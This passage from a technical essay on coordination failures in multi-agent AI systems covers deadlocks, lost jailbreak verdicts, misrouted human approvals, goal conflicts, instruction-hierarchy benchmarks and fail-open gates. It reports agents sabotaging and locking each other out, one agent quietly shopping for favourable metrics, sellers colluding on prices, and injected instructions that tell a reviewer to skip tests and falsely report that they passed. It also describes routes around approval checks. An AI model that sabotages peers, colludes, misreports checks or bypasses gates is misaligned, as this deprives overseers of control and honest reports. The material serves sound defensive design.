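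The team wrote a repair, but the project's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because they thought it had not been tested enough. The Remote Agent ran a new six-hour programme on Friday with the faulty code still in place. The managers judged from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur, although the flight record of one deadlock in about 20 hours was less reassuring. The team also prepared a procedure to achieve most of the remaining goals if the deadlock recurred. It did not recur, and the Remote Agent met the last 30% of its objectives.

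A signal was also missing in Friday's run, when supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. The Remote Agent therefore stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. The executive had a rule for what to do without that confirmation, whereas the two threads had no rule for a missing signal and would each have waited forever.

### Finding the error again

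The NASA group that had done the 1997 analysis heard about the failure and asked whether its methods could have caught the error. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. It got the executive's source code on Friday and avoided contact with the flight team.

Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to the others without saying where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning, the second team had built a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool that translates Java programs into SPIN's language, found a deadlock in the model, the same one that had happened in flight. Reducing the code to a model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997.

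This is weaker evidence for automatic checking than it might seem, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. The tool confirmed a suspicion about a small piece of code, which is easier than searching an entire program. The researchers had also simplified the event counter so that it went 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. Three new events in a row would return the counter to the same value, as if none had occurred, so the tool could have reported a fault that the real program did not have. But the deadlock it found needs only one badly timed event, so it did not depend on this simplification.

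The 1997 analysis did not prevent the failure because it did not cover the code that failed. It was meant to evaluate the method, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Requiring every part of the program to use a safe test-and-wait operation might have helped more than repairing the daemon alone, because it would also have protected code written later.

The gap between the test and the wait was very short on the spacecraft, but in a language-model agent it can last as long as a model call. Suppose the planner in the release system reads its mailbox, finds it empty, and calls the model to decide whether any work remains. The model takes 20 seconds to conclude that none does, and the session ends. If the monitor's warning arrives during those 20 seconds, it stays in the mailbox unread. To prevent this, the scaffold has to check the mailbox again and end the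 session in one step, with no delivery possible in between. It also needs to start a new session, or alert a person, when a message arrives for a planner that has already stopped.

### Verdicts that reach nobody

A signal can also disappear because no component accepts it. Better timing doesn't help, since the signal gets lost in every interleaving.

A sample program in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for connecting agents and ordinary programs into workflows, had this problem. One agent checks a user's question for a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model ignore its rules. It passes its verdict to a small program, which prepares the input for a second agent that answers the user. In joslat's *.NET* (2025), a GitHub discussion of the sample, a user reported that the first agent worked correctly and printed "JAILBREAK: DETECTED", but the workflow then ended without an error message and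 none of the later steps ran.

The sample's author, joslat, traced this to a change in the framework. An agent used to send its messages one at a time, but now it sent them together as a list. The framework delivers a message only to a step that accepts its exact data type, and the next step accepted a single message. A list is a different type even if it contains only one message, so the framework found no receiver and dropped the verdict. The author fixed this by making the next step accept a list.

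Chen and colleagues describe a separate bug report about the same sample, in which a step sends a "JailbreakDecision", a data type that no later step accepts. The details differ slightly, and the two accounts may concern different versions of the code, but nothing receives the verdict in either.

The second agent could not answer until the verdict arrived, so losing the verdict blocked every question, including jailbreaks and harmless questions about photosynthesis and the capital of France. If the second agent had started immediately and the verdict could only interrupt it, the same fault would have let every jailbreak through.

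A person's decision can get lost in the same way. In monuminu's *Python*, a bug report from October 2025, a developer used the Agent Framework to process an insurance claim for $8,500. An AI component recommended further investigation, and a person had to approve or reject the recommendation. The person answered "APPROVE", but no component received the answer. The framework logged a warning, and the workflow stopped at the approval step. According to the log, the framework addressed the answer to the step before the human review, but the code in the report handles such answers in the step after it, which may be why the answer wasn't received.

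A program can look for such faults before the workflow runs by checking that some later step accepts each type of message. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* lists this among the checks that the Agent Framework performs when it builds a workflow. Such checks evidently miss many faults. Chen and colleagues collected 135 faulty workflows from bug reports, 26 of them built with the Agent Framework, and every one passed its own framework's built-in checks.

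For urgent warnings, the sender can also request an acknowledgement. When the monitor in the release system orders a halt, it could alert a person if the deployment tool doesn't confirm within five seconds that it has stopped. The tool itself has to send this confirmation after stopping, because a receipt from the mailbox would show only that the message had arrived.

### Confirmations at the wrong point

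A confirmation that reaches a component still fails as a check if it answers a different question. Several reports of this problem involve LangGraph, where a step can pause to ask a person a question. In January 2025, a user of LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version, reported that the program waited for an answer the first time it asked but not the second. Chen and colleagues cite this report as an example of confirmations in the wrong order.

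An older report on the Python version, *Resume value get reused when resuming parent graph which has subgraph* (2024), describes a program that used one answer for two questions. The reporter, chinazhangyujia, built a workflow that contained a smaller workflow with two steps, each of which had to ask a person for input. The program stopped correctly at the first question, but after the person answered, it continued without stopping at the second question and gave the second step the first answer. Another user reproduced the fault, and a third found that the first answer was still on the list of pending answers when the program reached the second question.

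This is more dangerous than the lost verdict in Microsoft's sample, where nothing went through. If the first question was whether to run the tests and the second whether to deploy, a single "yes" would approve both.

Similar mistakes can occur even when LangGraph works as its developers intended. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a paused step does not continue from the line where it stopped. It starts again from the beginning, and the framework supplies the answers it already has in order, so that the first answer goes to the first question the step reaches. Suppose a step in the release system asks two questions:

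1. The disk is nearly full, so the step asks whether it may delete old test files. The person says yes.
2. The step starts again. Another component has freed some space in the meantime, so the step skips the question about the files.
3. The first question it now reaches is whether to deploy version 7. The framework supplies the stored "yes".

The system deploys version 7 even though nobody has seen the question. LangChain warns developers not to skip or reorder questions within a step. This rule is easy to break when the questions depend on a language model's output, because the model runs again after the pause and its output may differ.

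The request to pause can itself be missed. LangGraph pauses a step by raising an exception, the mechanism programs normally use to report errors. Programmers often wrap risky operations in code that catches every exception and carries on. If they wrap a request for a person's approval this way, their code catches the exception before it reaches LangGraph, and the program continues without waiting, even though the approval step is still in the source code.

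Chen and colleagues cite a December 2025 report on deepagents, a library built on LangGraph. When a subagent paused for a person's decision, resuming it worked if the person approved the action but failed if the person edited or rejected it. A test that tried only approvals would have missed the failure.

A confirmation can also come too early. In a project built with Microsoft's framework, Chen and colleagues found that the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. The developers have since fixed this.

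The safest way to match answers with questions is to give each question its own identifier and have the answer repeat it. LangChain recommends this when several branches of a workflow pause at once and a person answers their questions together. In the release system, the answer would name the question and the version, as in "yes to question 12, deploy version 7". If the deployment tool received a "yes" to question 11, about deleting old test files, it would have no permission to deploy anything.

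## Goal conflict between components

Components can exchange every message correctly and still work against each other, because their instructions may conflict. Suppose the operator of the release system tells the planner to get the login fix live by 5 p.m. on Friday, and judges the planner by how many deadlines it meets. The operator also tells the reviewing subagent to block any version that hasn't passed 24 hours of tests. If the fix is ready at noon on Thursday, the tests end at noon on Friday and the system can follow both instructions. But it can't follow both if the fix isn't ready until 6 p.m. on Thursday, because the tests then end an hour after the deadline.

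A fix that is ready at time t and needs tests that take time T can meet a deadline D only if t + T ≤ D. The instructions are the same whether or not this holds, and they conflict only when the work runs late, so a designer who reads them side by side may see nothing wrong.

### Incompatible goals, interfering plans and clashing instructions

Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, put the problem formally. Two parts of a system, F1 and F2, are each designed to meet a requirement, R1 and R2. They conflict if the combined system does not meet both:

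F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ R1 ∧ R2

This can happen for two reasons, which need different remedies. The goals may be incompatible under any schedule, as when the fix is ready on Thursday evening. Only this case is a goal conflict in the strict sense. In the other case, the goals are compatible but the plans for reaching them interfere. For example, the coding subagent loads sample accounts into the test server's database, gives up the server while it finishes the fix, and comes back later to test it. Meanwhile, the reviewing subagent empties the database to start reviewing another version. The coding subagent's test then fails because the accounts are gone, although both subagents would have succeeded if the reviewing subagent had waited.

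Instructions can also clash inside a single component when they come from sources with different authority. Suppose the operator requires the reviewing subagent to run every test, but the planner tells it to skip the slow ones. The subagent should run every test, because the operator outranks the planner. How reliably language models follow that ranking is an open question.

### Plans that undo one another

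AI researchers ran into interfering plans in the early 1970s, in programs that planned for a single agent. The standard example, the Sussman anomaly, has three blocks. Block C sits on A, and B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning programs of the time treated this as two goals and tried to achieve them one after the other. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces what happens:

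1. The program starts with "A on B". It takes C off A and puts A on B.
2. It turns to "B on C". It has to clear B first, so it takes A off again, which undoes the first goal.
3. It puts B on C, and then puts A on B a second time.

Starting with "A on B" takes five moves, and starting with "B on C" takes even more. The shortest plan has three moves: clear A, put B on C, put A on B. The first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C", so a program that finishes one goal before starting the next will never find this plan.

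Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, does find it. It records a holding period for each goal, the time the goal has to stay true once achieved. If a step would break a holding period, the program tries the goals in the opposite order. If that fails, it moves the offending step to an earlier point in the plan.

Two subagents with one goal each could do worse than five moves. If one puts A back on B whenever it comes off, and the other keeps removing A to free B, they are in a livelock even though a three-move plan exists. Other interference cannot be undone. Tate mentions swapping the values in two registers, where copying the first value over the second destroys the value that the other half of the swap needs.

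*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) describes an agent that pursues several goals at once. For each goal, the agent keeps a summary of the conditions its plans need and the effects they have, separating what is certain from what depends on the choice of plan. It uses these summaries to delay any step that would undo a condition a goal still relies on. In the database example, the summary for the coding subagent's goal would include the sample accounts, and the one for a review would include an empty database. A scheduler with both summaries would delay the review until the test had finished.

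The method requires someone to write down every plan's conditions and effects in advance, and the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. It also needs an explicit statement of what each goal is meant to achieve. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, distinguishes the state a goal seeks from the plans for reaching it. An agent that has only the plans cannot check whether another goal interferes with the state those plans are meant to reach. Few systems seem to have used such checks, even when programmers wrote goals in a formal language. In 2011, Winikoff's *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* called agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about interactions between goals and found that Jason, JACK and 2APL did not try to detect them.

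### Feature interaction

Telephone engineers had a related problem when they combined services that different teams had built. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) collects examples. In one, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. In another, Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, and Bob's forwarding feature passes the call to Carol with Bob's number as the source, so the block has no effect. A gate that screens requests by sender has the same weakness if the planner forwards other agents' requests under its own name.

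The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. The release system's five components form 10 pairs, and 20 components would form 190, not counting interactions that require three components.

To find interactions before they cause trouble, an engineer needs a specification of each feature and of how the system combines them. Even then, it may be unclear whether an interaction is a fault, because the right behaviour can depend on why people chose their settings. In one of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should follow him there. With the same settings, Alice's calls should not go on to Carol if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is his secretary.

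Goal conflicts are harder to predict when components are learned. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel explain that a conventional specification defines whether an output is right or wrong for a given input, but engineers judge a machine-learning model by how often it is right. The accuracy rates of individual components do not combine into a prediction about the whole system. They also note that components can interact without exchanging messages, as when a heater warms a room while another device opens the window. Subagents that change the same files or database affect each other in the same way.

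### Goals stated in ordinary language

A language model can act on the instruction "Keep releases on schedule", but the instruction leaves out almost everything these older methods need, including the conditions the planner relies on and the effects its actions may have. A language-model subagent also works out its plan as it goes and may choose a different one next time, so nobody can summarise its plans in advance. The scaffold can at least list what a subagent's tools allow it to change. But if a subagent can run any shell command, that list covers nearly everything, and every pair of goals would appear to interfere.

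Another language model could read two instructions and judge whether they conflict. It would probably catch an explicit contradiction, but it could not catch the conflict over the Friday deadline without knowing how long the tests take and when the fix will be ready. Its failure to find a conflict would not prove that none exists.

It is more dependable to store the few relevant facts in a form that an ordinary program can check. If the scaffold has the deadline, the length of the tests and the latest estimate for the fix, it can recheck whether t + T ≤ D each time an estimate changes. It then detects the conflict by Thursday evening, while there is still time to choose between the goals.

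### The migration experiment

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested what language-model agents do when their goals conflict. Three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each had to port the same Python program to a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model, in a setting inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use.

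All the models quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. They shut each other out of the machine, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue the fight.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
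- No settlement within the four hours.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. On a live service, an hour of lockouts could do serious damage even if the agents later made peace. A truce also doesn't mean that the users got what they wanted, since the program could be moved to only one of the three languages.

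With 120 episodes, the 95% interval is roughly 94% to 99.5%. But all the episodes used the same dispute, so the result may not apply to other disputes. Three copies of one model may also agree more easily than three different models would.

### Subagents under one planner

The agents in this experiment were peers, with no planner assigning their tasks. They had to discover one another through damage to their work, and at least some had full administrator rights on the shared machine. In the release system, one planner assigns all the tasks and can compare them. The subagents know that others exist and can ask the planner about a surprising change. Open sabotage is therefore less likely, and a well-designed scaffold can make its worst forms impossible by withholding the rights one subagent would need to lock another out.

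The initial misunderstanding could still occur, because a planner may assign incompatible tasks hours apart without noticing, and a subagent that finds its files changed has much the same evidence as the agents in the experiment. Labelling every change with its author and task would make an innocent explanation easier to find. Anthropic did not test a version with a planner. In its closest experiment, groups of agents built a computer game, and one version of the prompt made a single agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference to the results, but those agents shared a goal, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about conflict.

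When a planner is in charge, excessive deference may be a greater danger than conflict. A coding subagent that defers will rarely fight over files, but a reviewing subagent that defers to a planner with a deadline may approve a version that it should block. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. OpenAI was explaining an incident in which its agents coordinated a real attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even if each agent accepts it, so tests of individual subagents can miss the problem.

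### Fixed priority

The simplest way to settle a conflict between goals is to rank them in advance, so that the lower-ranked goal gives way. Making one component wait, as the Remote Agent's lock table did, only determines which component goes first, so it cannot help when both goals are permanent.

Ranking goals is predictable and quick, but when two goals conflict, the lower-ranked one is abandoned entirely. Chu and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that carries a donated organ to a hospital. One feature steers it to the hospital as efficiently as possible. Another directs it to the nearest landing place if the battery falls below 10%. When turbulence drains the battery in mid-flight, the two features issue conflicting commands. If the landing feature always takes priority, the drone lands safely but the organ may expire.

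The losing component may also get no signal that it was overridden. Zave describes a telephone system in which several features can handle a busy line, but only the one with the highest priority acts. The others do nothing, although each should act according to its own description. In the release system, suppose the monitor's order to return to version 6 overrides the planner's order to deploy version 7. The scaffold should notify the planner, which may otherwise keep sending the same order.

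### Do models follow an instruction hierarchy?

An ordinary program can apply a ranking exactly if the competing orders reach it in a fixed format. When the orders are passages of text in a model's context, the model has to apply the ranking itself. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The application's instructions, in the system prompt, outrank the user's, which outrank any in a tool's output. OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in the Model Spec. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the Model Spec's five levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline.

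In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. In some conflicts, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, a tool's output contained an instruction the user had not authorised. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction. Its last two columns split the results for tool conflicts by whether the system prompt warned the model about untrusted tool output.

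| Model | System over user | User over tool, all tests | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

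The models behaved correctly in about 97% of comparable tasks without a conflict, so a general lack of ability does not explain the failures. The best models in the table do very well, and stronger ones have come out since. But the conflicting instructions came from fixed templates, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the model.

On average, models resisted in only 45.4% of cases when a tool's output included an instruction to misreport its contents, and in 63.9% when the instruction was to skip a required tool call. Such instructions could undermine a safety check if, for example, a comment in code under review contained instructions for the reviewing subagent to skip the tests and report that they had passed. When a system prompt banned all tool calls and a user asked for one, models obeyed the system prompt in only 53.2% of cases on average. If a subagent should make no tool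 calls, the scaffold should therefore give it no tools.

Agent systems may need more levels of authority than the system, user and tool roles provide. An operator might want the monitor to outrank the planner and the planner to outrank other subagents, even though all their messages arrive in the same role. Zhang and colleagues gave models 853 tasks in which numbered tags marked up to 12 levels of authority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels.

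The scoring makes these results look worse than they are, because one mistake fails the whole task. A model that followed each of six independent instructions correctly 87% of the time would pass only 43% of tasks. Adding levels and conflicts still lowered accuracy when the number of instructions to obey stayed constant. On coding tasks, accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest. Writing the ranks in a different notation, with the same order, lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about eight points each. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

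Training also helps. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that models can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to produce training examples automatically. The method pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce one response that obeys the higher-ranking instruction and one that doesn't.

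Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could not settle the dispute over the Friday deadline, because the hierarchy ranks instructions by source, and the planner and the reviewing subagent both get theirs from the same operator. The operator has to rank the goals, for instance by deciding that an untested version never goes live, however late the release. The deployment tool can then enforce that decision whatever the planner's model does, though it still depends on the reviewing subagent for an honest approval.

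### Vetoes and compromises

A veto, such as the reviewing subagent's veto over deployment, lets one component stop an action without letting it choose another. This suits conflicts in which doing nothing is usually safe, and it doesn't require comparing the two goals. Kästner and colleagues describe a similar rule for self-driving cars, in which the car takes the lowest of the target speeds its components suggest.

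Each additional veto makes it more likely that good work gets blocked. If three independent gates each wrongly reject 5% of sound versions, together they block about 14%. A veto is also less useful when inaction does harm. If the live version is leaking customers' data, blocking the repair until 24 hours of tests have finished puts testing ahead of the more urgent goal of stopping the leak. For the organ drone, both flying on and landing carry risks.

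Chu and colleagues propose weakening one or both requirements just enough to make them compatible. The drone could lower its landing threshold from 10% to 5%, or fly more slowly and lower it only to 8%. Their program searches for the smallest such change and stays within limits the operator set. They tested it on simulated drones with four features. In the release system, cutting the tests from 24 hours to 23 or moving the deadline to 6 p.m. would resolve the Thursday-evening conflict.

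Compromise requires goals with measurable quantities, and someone has to decide how far each goal can be relaxed. Without a minimum testing time, a planner that is always slightly late could keep cutting testing time, an hour at a time. Some rules can't be partly met. The reviewing subagent has either approved version 7 or not, so a compromise on approval would break the rule.

### Negotiation

The truces in the migration experiment show that agents can sometimes settle a conflict that nobody planned for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to measure how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

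The contest ended the conflict, and it may have picked the fastest program. But the users had asked for particular languages, and none of them had agreed to choose by performance. An agent can reasonably negotiate matters its user left open, such as when it uses the test server. It has no authority to change the task itself, so a settlement that does so should count as a proposal until the users accept it.

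Agents can also agree with each other at the expense of outsiders. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed as sellers of the same product. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A planner and a reviewing subagent could similarly agree that the reviewer will skip half the tests so that the planner can meet its release date, and no conflict would appear in the log. A scaffold can let them discuss when a review takes place and what the objections mean, but it should not let them change the conditions for approval.

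### Referral to a person

A person with authority over both goals can change them, which the components cannot do. The operator can move the deadline, shorten the tests or decide that this release matters less than it seemed. Referral is also the only one of these methods that can handle Zave's forwarded calls, where the right answer depends on reasons nobody wrote down.

Referring a conflict to a person delays the work and takes up that person's attention. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Because people who get too many requests stop reading them closely, components should refer only conflicts that no existing rule settles.

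The question also has to describe the conflict. The scaffold can tell the operator that the tests end at 6 p.m. and the deadline is 5 p.m., then ask whether to release late or shorten the tests by an hour. An operator who is asked only "Approve version 8?" is more likely to say yes quickly. Sending the question on Thursday evening leaves the operator almost a full day to decide.

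## When a check cannot answer

Deadlock, starvation and lost verdicts can all keep a gate from answering. If the deployment tool waits indefinitely for the reviewing subagent, releases stop, but nothing is released unreviewed. The danger often comes from how the operator fixes the stall. Suppose releases keep stalling because the reviewing subagent is stuck in the queue for the test server, so the operator gives the deployment tool a 30-minute time limit. The next time the subagent gets stuck, the limit expires and the tool moves on to whatever instruction follows the wait. If that instruction deploys the version, a shortage of test servers has led to an unreviewed release.

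### Failing open and failing closed

A check that gives no answer fails open if the action goes ahead and fails closed if the action stops. Every check does one or the other, even if nobody chose which, because the program has to do something after an error.

| What happens to the reviewing subagent | If the gate fails open | If the gate fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeds its time limit | Version 7 goes live unreviewed, and a later objection means a rollback | Version 7 waits, and a late approval can still release it |
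| It crashes | Every version goes live unreviewed until someone notices | No version goes live until someone restarts it |
| It uses up its token budget | Releases continue without reviews, probably on the busiest days | Releases stop until someone raises the budget or it refills |
| It needs a decision from a person who is away | Silence counts as a yes, so releases at night have no human check | The request stays pending until the person returns |

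People soon notice a broken gate that fails closed, because work stops. A broken gate that fails open causes no complaints and may even speed up releases, so it can stay broken for weeks. A scaffold that lets an action through unchecked should therefore at least alert someone.

Monitors fail open by design: if one stops working, the system keeps running because no other component waits for its reports. A scaffold can change this by requiring regular reports. If a monitor normally reports every 10 seconds, the deployment tool can pause a release after 30 seconds without a report.

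### An urgent rollback

A release system that fails closed guarantees that an unapproved version never goes live, but it can also block an urgent rollback. Suppose version 7 is exposing customers' data, the reviewing subagent has crashed, and the monitor orders a return to version 6. If the deployment tool checks with the reviewing subagent before every deployment, it gets no answer and refuses the rollback, so the leak continues.

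The rule requires only that the version being deployed has been approved, and the reviewing subagent approved version 6 before it first went live. If approvals remain valid after their first use, the tool could look up the stored approval and roll back without the subagent. An emergency repair would be harder, because version 8 has no approval yet. The operator would have to name a person in advance who may approve it in the subagent's place.

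The safer default depends on the action. Let p be the chance that the unchecked action is a mistake, H the harm a mistake would do, and D the harm from waiting until the check works again. Failing open does less harm on average if

p × H < D.

Suppose a mistake costs $20,000. If a new feature has a 5% chance of being faulty, failing open costs $1,000 on average, while delaying the feature costs $200, so the gate should fail closed. If a rollback has a 1% chance of going wrong, perhaps because version 6 can't read the current database, failing open costs $200 on average, while delaying the rollback lets the leak do $10,000 of damage, so the gate should fail open. These figures are invented, but the two cases differ enough that rough estimates would be sufficient.

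### How load raises the share of unchecked actions

Suppose the reviewing subagent takes an average of six minutes per version, so it can review ten an hour. The gate fails open after 30 minutes. Versions arrive at random times, and the subagent reviews them in the order they arrive. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones are rare. If no version had to queue, e^(−30/6), or 0.7%, of reviews would take more than 30 minutes.

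With a queue, a standard result from queueing theory gives the share of versions that reach the time limit:

unchecked share = e^(−(1 − ρ) × T/m)

Here T is the time limit, m is the average review time, and ρ is the load, the fraction of the subagent's capacity in use.

| Versions per hour | Load | Unchecked share | Unchecked versions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.8% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 8.2% | 10 |
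| 8 | 80% | 36.8% | 71 |
| 9 | 90% | 60.7% | 131 |

Going from eight versions an hour to nine nearly doubles the number that go live unreviewed. At eight an hour, doubling the time limit would cut the unreviewed share to 13.5%. Adding a second reviewing subagent that takes half the versions would cut it to 5%, provided the two subagents don't have to use the same test server.

The formula assumes that the subagent finishes every review, even after the tool has stopped waiting. Cancelling those reviews would shorten the queue and lower the share. Cancelling matters most when versions arrive faster than the subagent can review them. At 15 versions an hour, at least a third must go unchecked even with cancellation. Without it, the queue grows until the subagent spends all its time on versions that are already live. Retrying can have the same effect. At eight versions an hour, retrying each timed-out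 review once would add about three requests an hour, for a total of 11, more than the subagent can handle.

Real review times will not follow this distribution exactly, and the unchecked versions may be worse than average. Large or confusing changes probably take longest to review, so a time limit that fails open tends to let through the versions that most need review.

### Defaults in two products

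Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has some checks that fail open and others that fail closed. Users can supply hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session. A hook that runs before each tool call can block the call, but Anthropic warns that it fails open by default. If the hook crashes, can't start or runs out of time, the call goes on to the remaining permission checks, so a mistyped file path is enough to disable the hook. The wrong exit code can also let a call through. A hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2, but many programs report failure with code 1, which normally lets the call continue.

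Since version 2.1.295, users can set a hook to block the action if the hook fails. Setting this explicitly is worthwhile because the default can depend on other software. For example, some hooks on Windows computers without Git Bash block the action when they fail, but can allow it once Git Bash is installed.

The setting has no effect on hooks that check whether a task is complete, including the gate for agent teams described earlier. When one of these hooks blocks, the model goes back to work, but it can't repair a hook that won't run. Failing closed could therefore trap the agent in a livelock.

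In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews most risky actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict, for example because it timed out. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code starts asking the user instead. In a run with no user to ask, the action doesn't happen and the agent continues with other work.

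The classifier also reviews a subagent's finished work. If the classifier is unavailable then, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This exception is reasonable because an unreviewed report does no damage until someone acts on it.

OpenClaw can ask for a user's approval through a companion app before it runs a command. If the app is unavailable, a setting called the ask fallback determines what happens. One version of OpenClaw's documentation gives "deny" as the default fallback, but another describes a default setup that doesn't ask for approval unless the user tightens it. The fallback only protects users if OpenClaw is set to ask for approval, so they need to check both settings on their own machines.

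### Retries

A scaffold that gets no answer often tries again. Querying a gate again only adds load, but an approved action can do harm if it is repeated. Suppose a person approves an email to 10,000 customers about the login fault. The mail tool sends it, but the connection drops before the tool can confirm this. The scaffold can't tell whether the email went out. It finds the approval still on record and sends the email again, although the person approved sending it only once.

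A single-use approval prevents the second email. But if the first attempt failed, the customers hear nothing until the person approves it again. A better solution is to give the approved action an identifier that every retry must include. The mail tool records the identifier in the same step that accepts the email, and returns the earlier result for any repeat.

A late retry can undo newer work, even when the action seems safe to repeat. Deploying version 7 twice in a row changes nothing the second time, but if version 8 goes live in between, the retry puts version 7 back.

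### Fallback routes

When the normal way of doing something fails, an agent may find another way that has no check. Suppose the only check on deployments is inside the deployment tool, and the tool is down. A coding subagent that can copy files to the live server with a shell command could then deploy unchecked code. The check should be at a point that every route must pass through. For example, the live server could accept only files whose fingerprints match those of approved files.

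Removing a tool does not always remove the ability it provided. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that has no editing tools but can still change files through the shell. Claude Code's Monitor tool can also start shell commands, and hooks written for the ordinary shell tool have checked these commands only since version 2.1.314.

OpenClaw's approval system had a similar fault. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28473*, versions before 2026.2.2 offered a second way to answer approval requests, which skipped the permission check that protected the direct way. Requests still needed approval, but someone without permission to approve them could do so.

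When a check is unavailable, a good fallback still includes a check. In auto mode, Anthropic's servers normally review Claude Code's actions. If the servers don't review a session, Claude Code itself sends requests to the classifier. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session begins in a mode that asks the user.

### What a subagent inherits

An agent can also get around a restriction by accident, by giving the work to a subagent that doesn't have it. To prevent this, the scaffold should allow a subagent only what both its parent's permissions and its own allow:

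P(subagent) = P(parent) ∩ P(own)

Claude Code follows this rule only in part. If the main session is in plan mode, which allows research but no edits, its subagents generally stay in plan mode too. If the main session asks the user for approval, a subagent can run in a different mode, but since version 2.1.267 it can't choose the one that skips permission checks. If the main session skips those checks, its subagents do too, even if their settings specify a stricter mode. To restrict a reviewer subagent in such a session, the user has to limit its tools or add deny rules, which block particular actions in every mode and also apply to subagents.

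Restrictions written as text are less likely to reach a subagent. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents start without the project's instruction file, to save time and money. Most subagents also have a separate context window, so a rule the user typed into the main conversation may reach them only if the main agent repeats it.

Even a restriction written as code can be missing when an agent runs. A project can define a subagent with its own hooks, but Claude Code ignores those hooks until the user marks the project's folder as trusted, because a hook from an unknown folder could be malicious. Until then, a subagent that depends on its own hook as a gate runs without that gate, though hooks from the user's general settings still apply.

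### When the context window runs out

An agent can also lose a rule it has received. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, many scaffolds replace the older history with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary has to be short and is meant to help the agent continue its task, so it can easily leave out an instruction about what the agent must not do.

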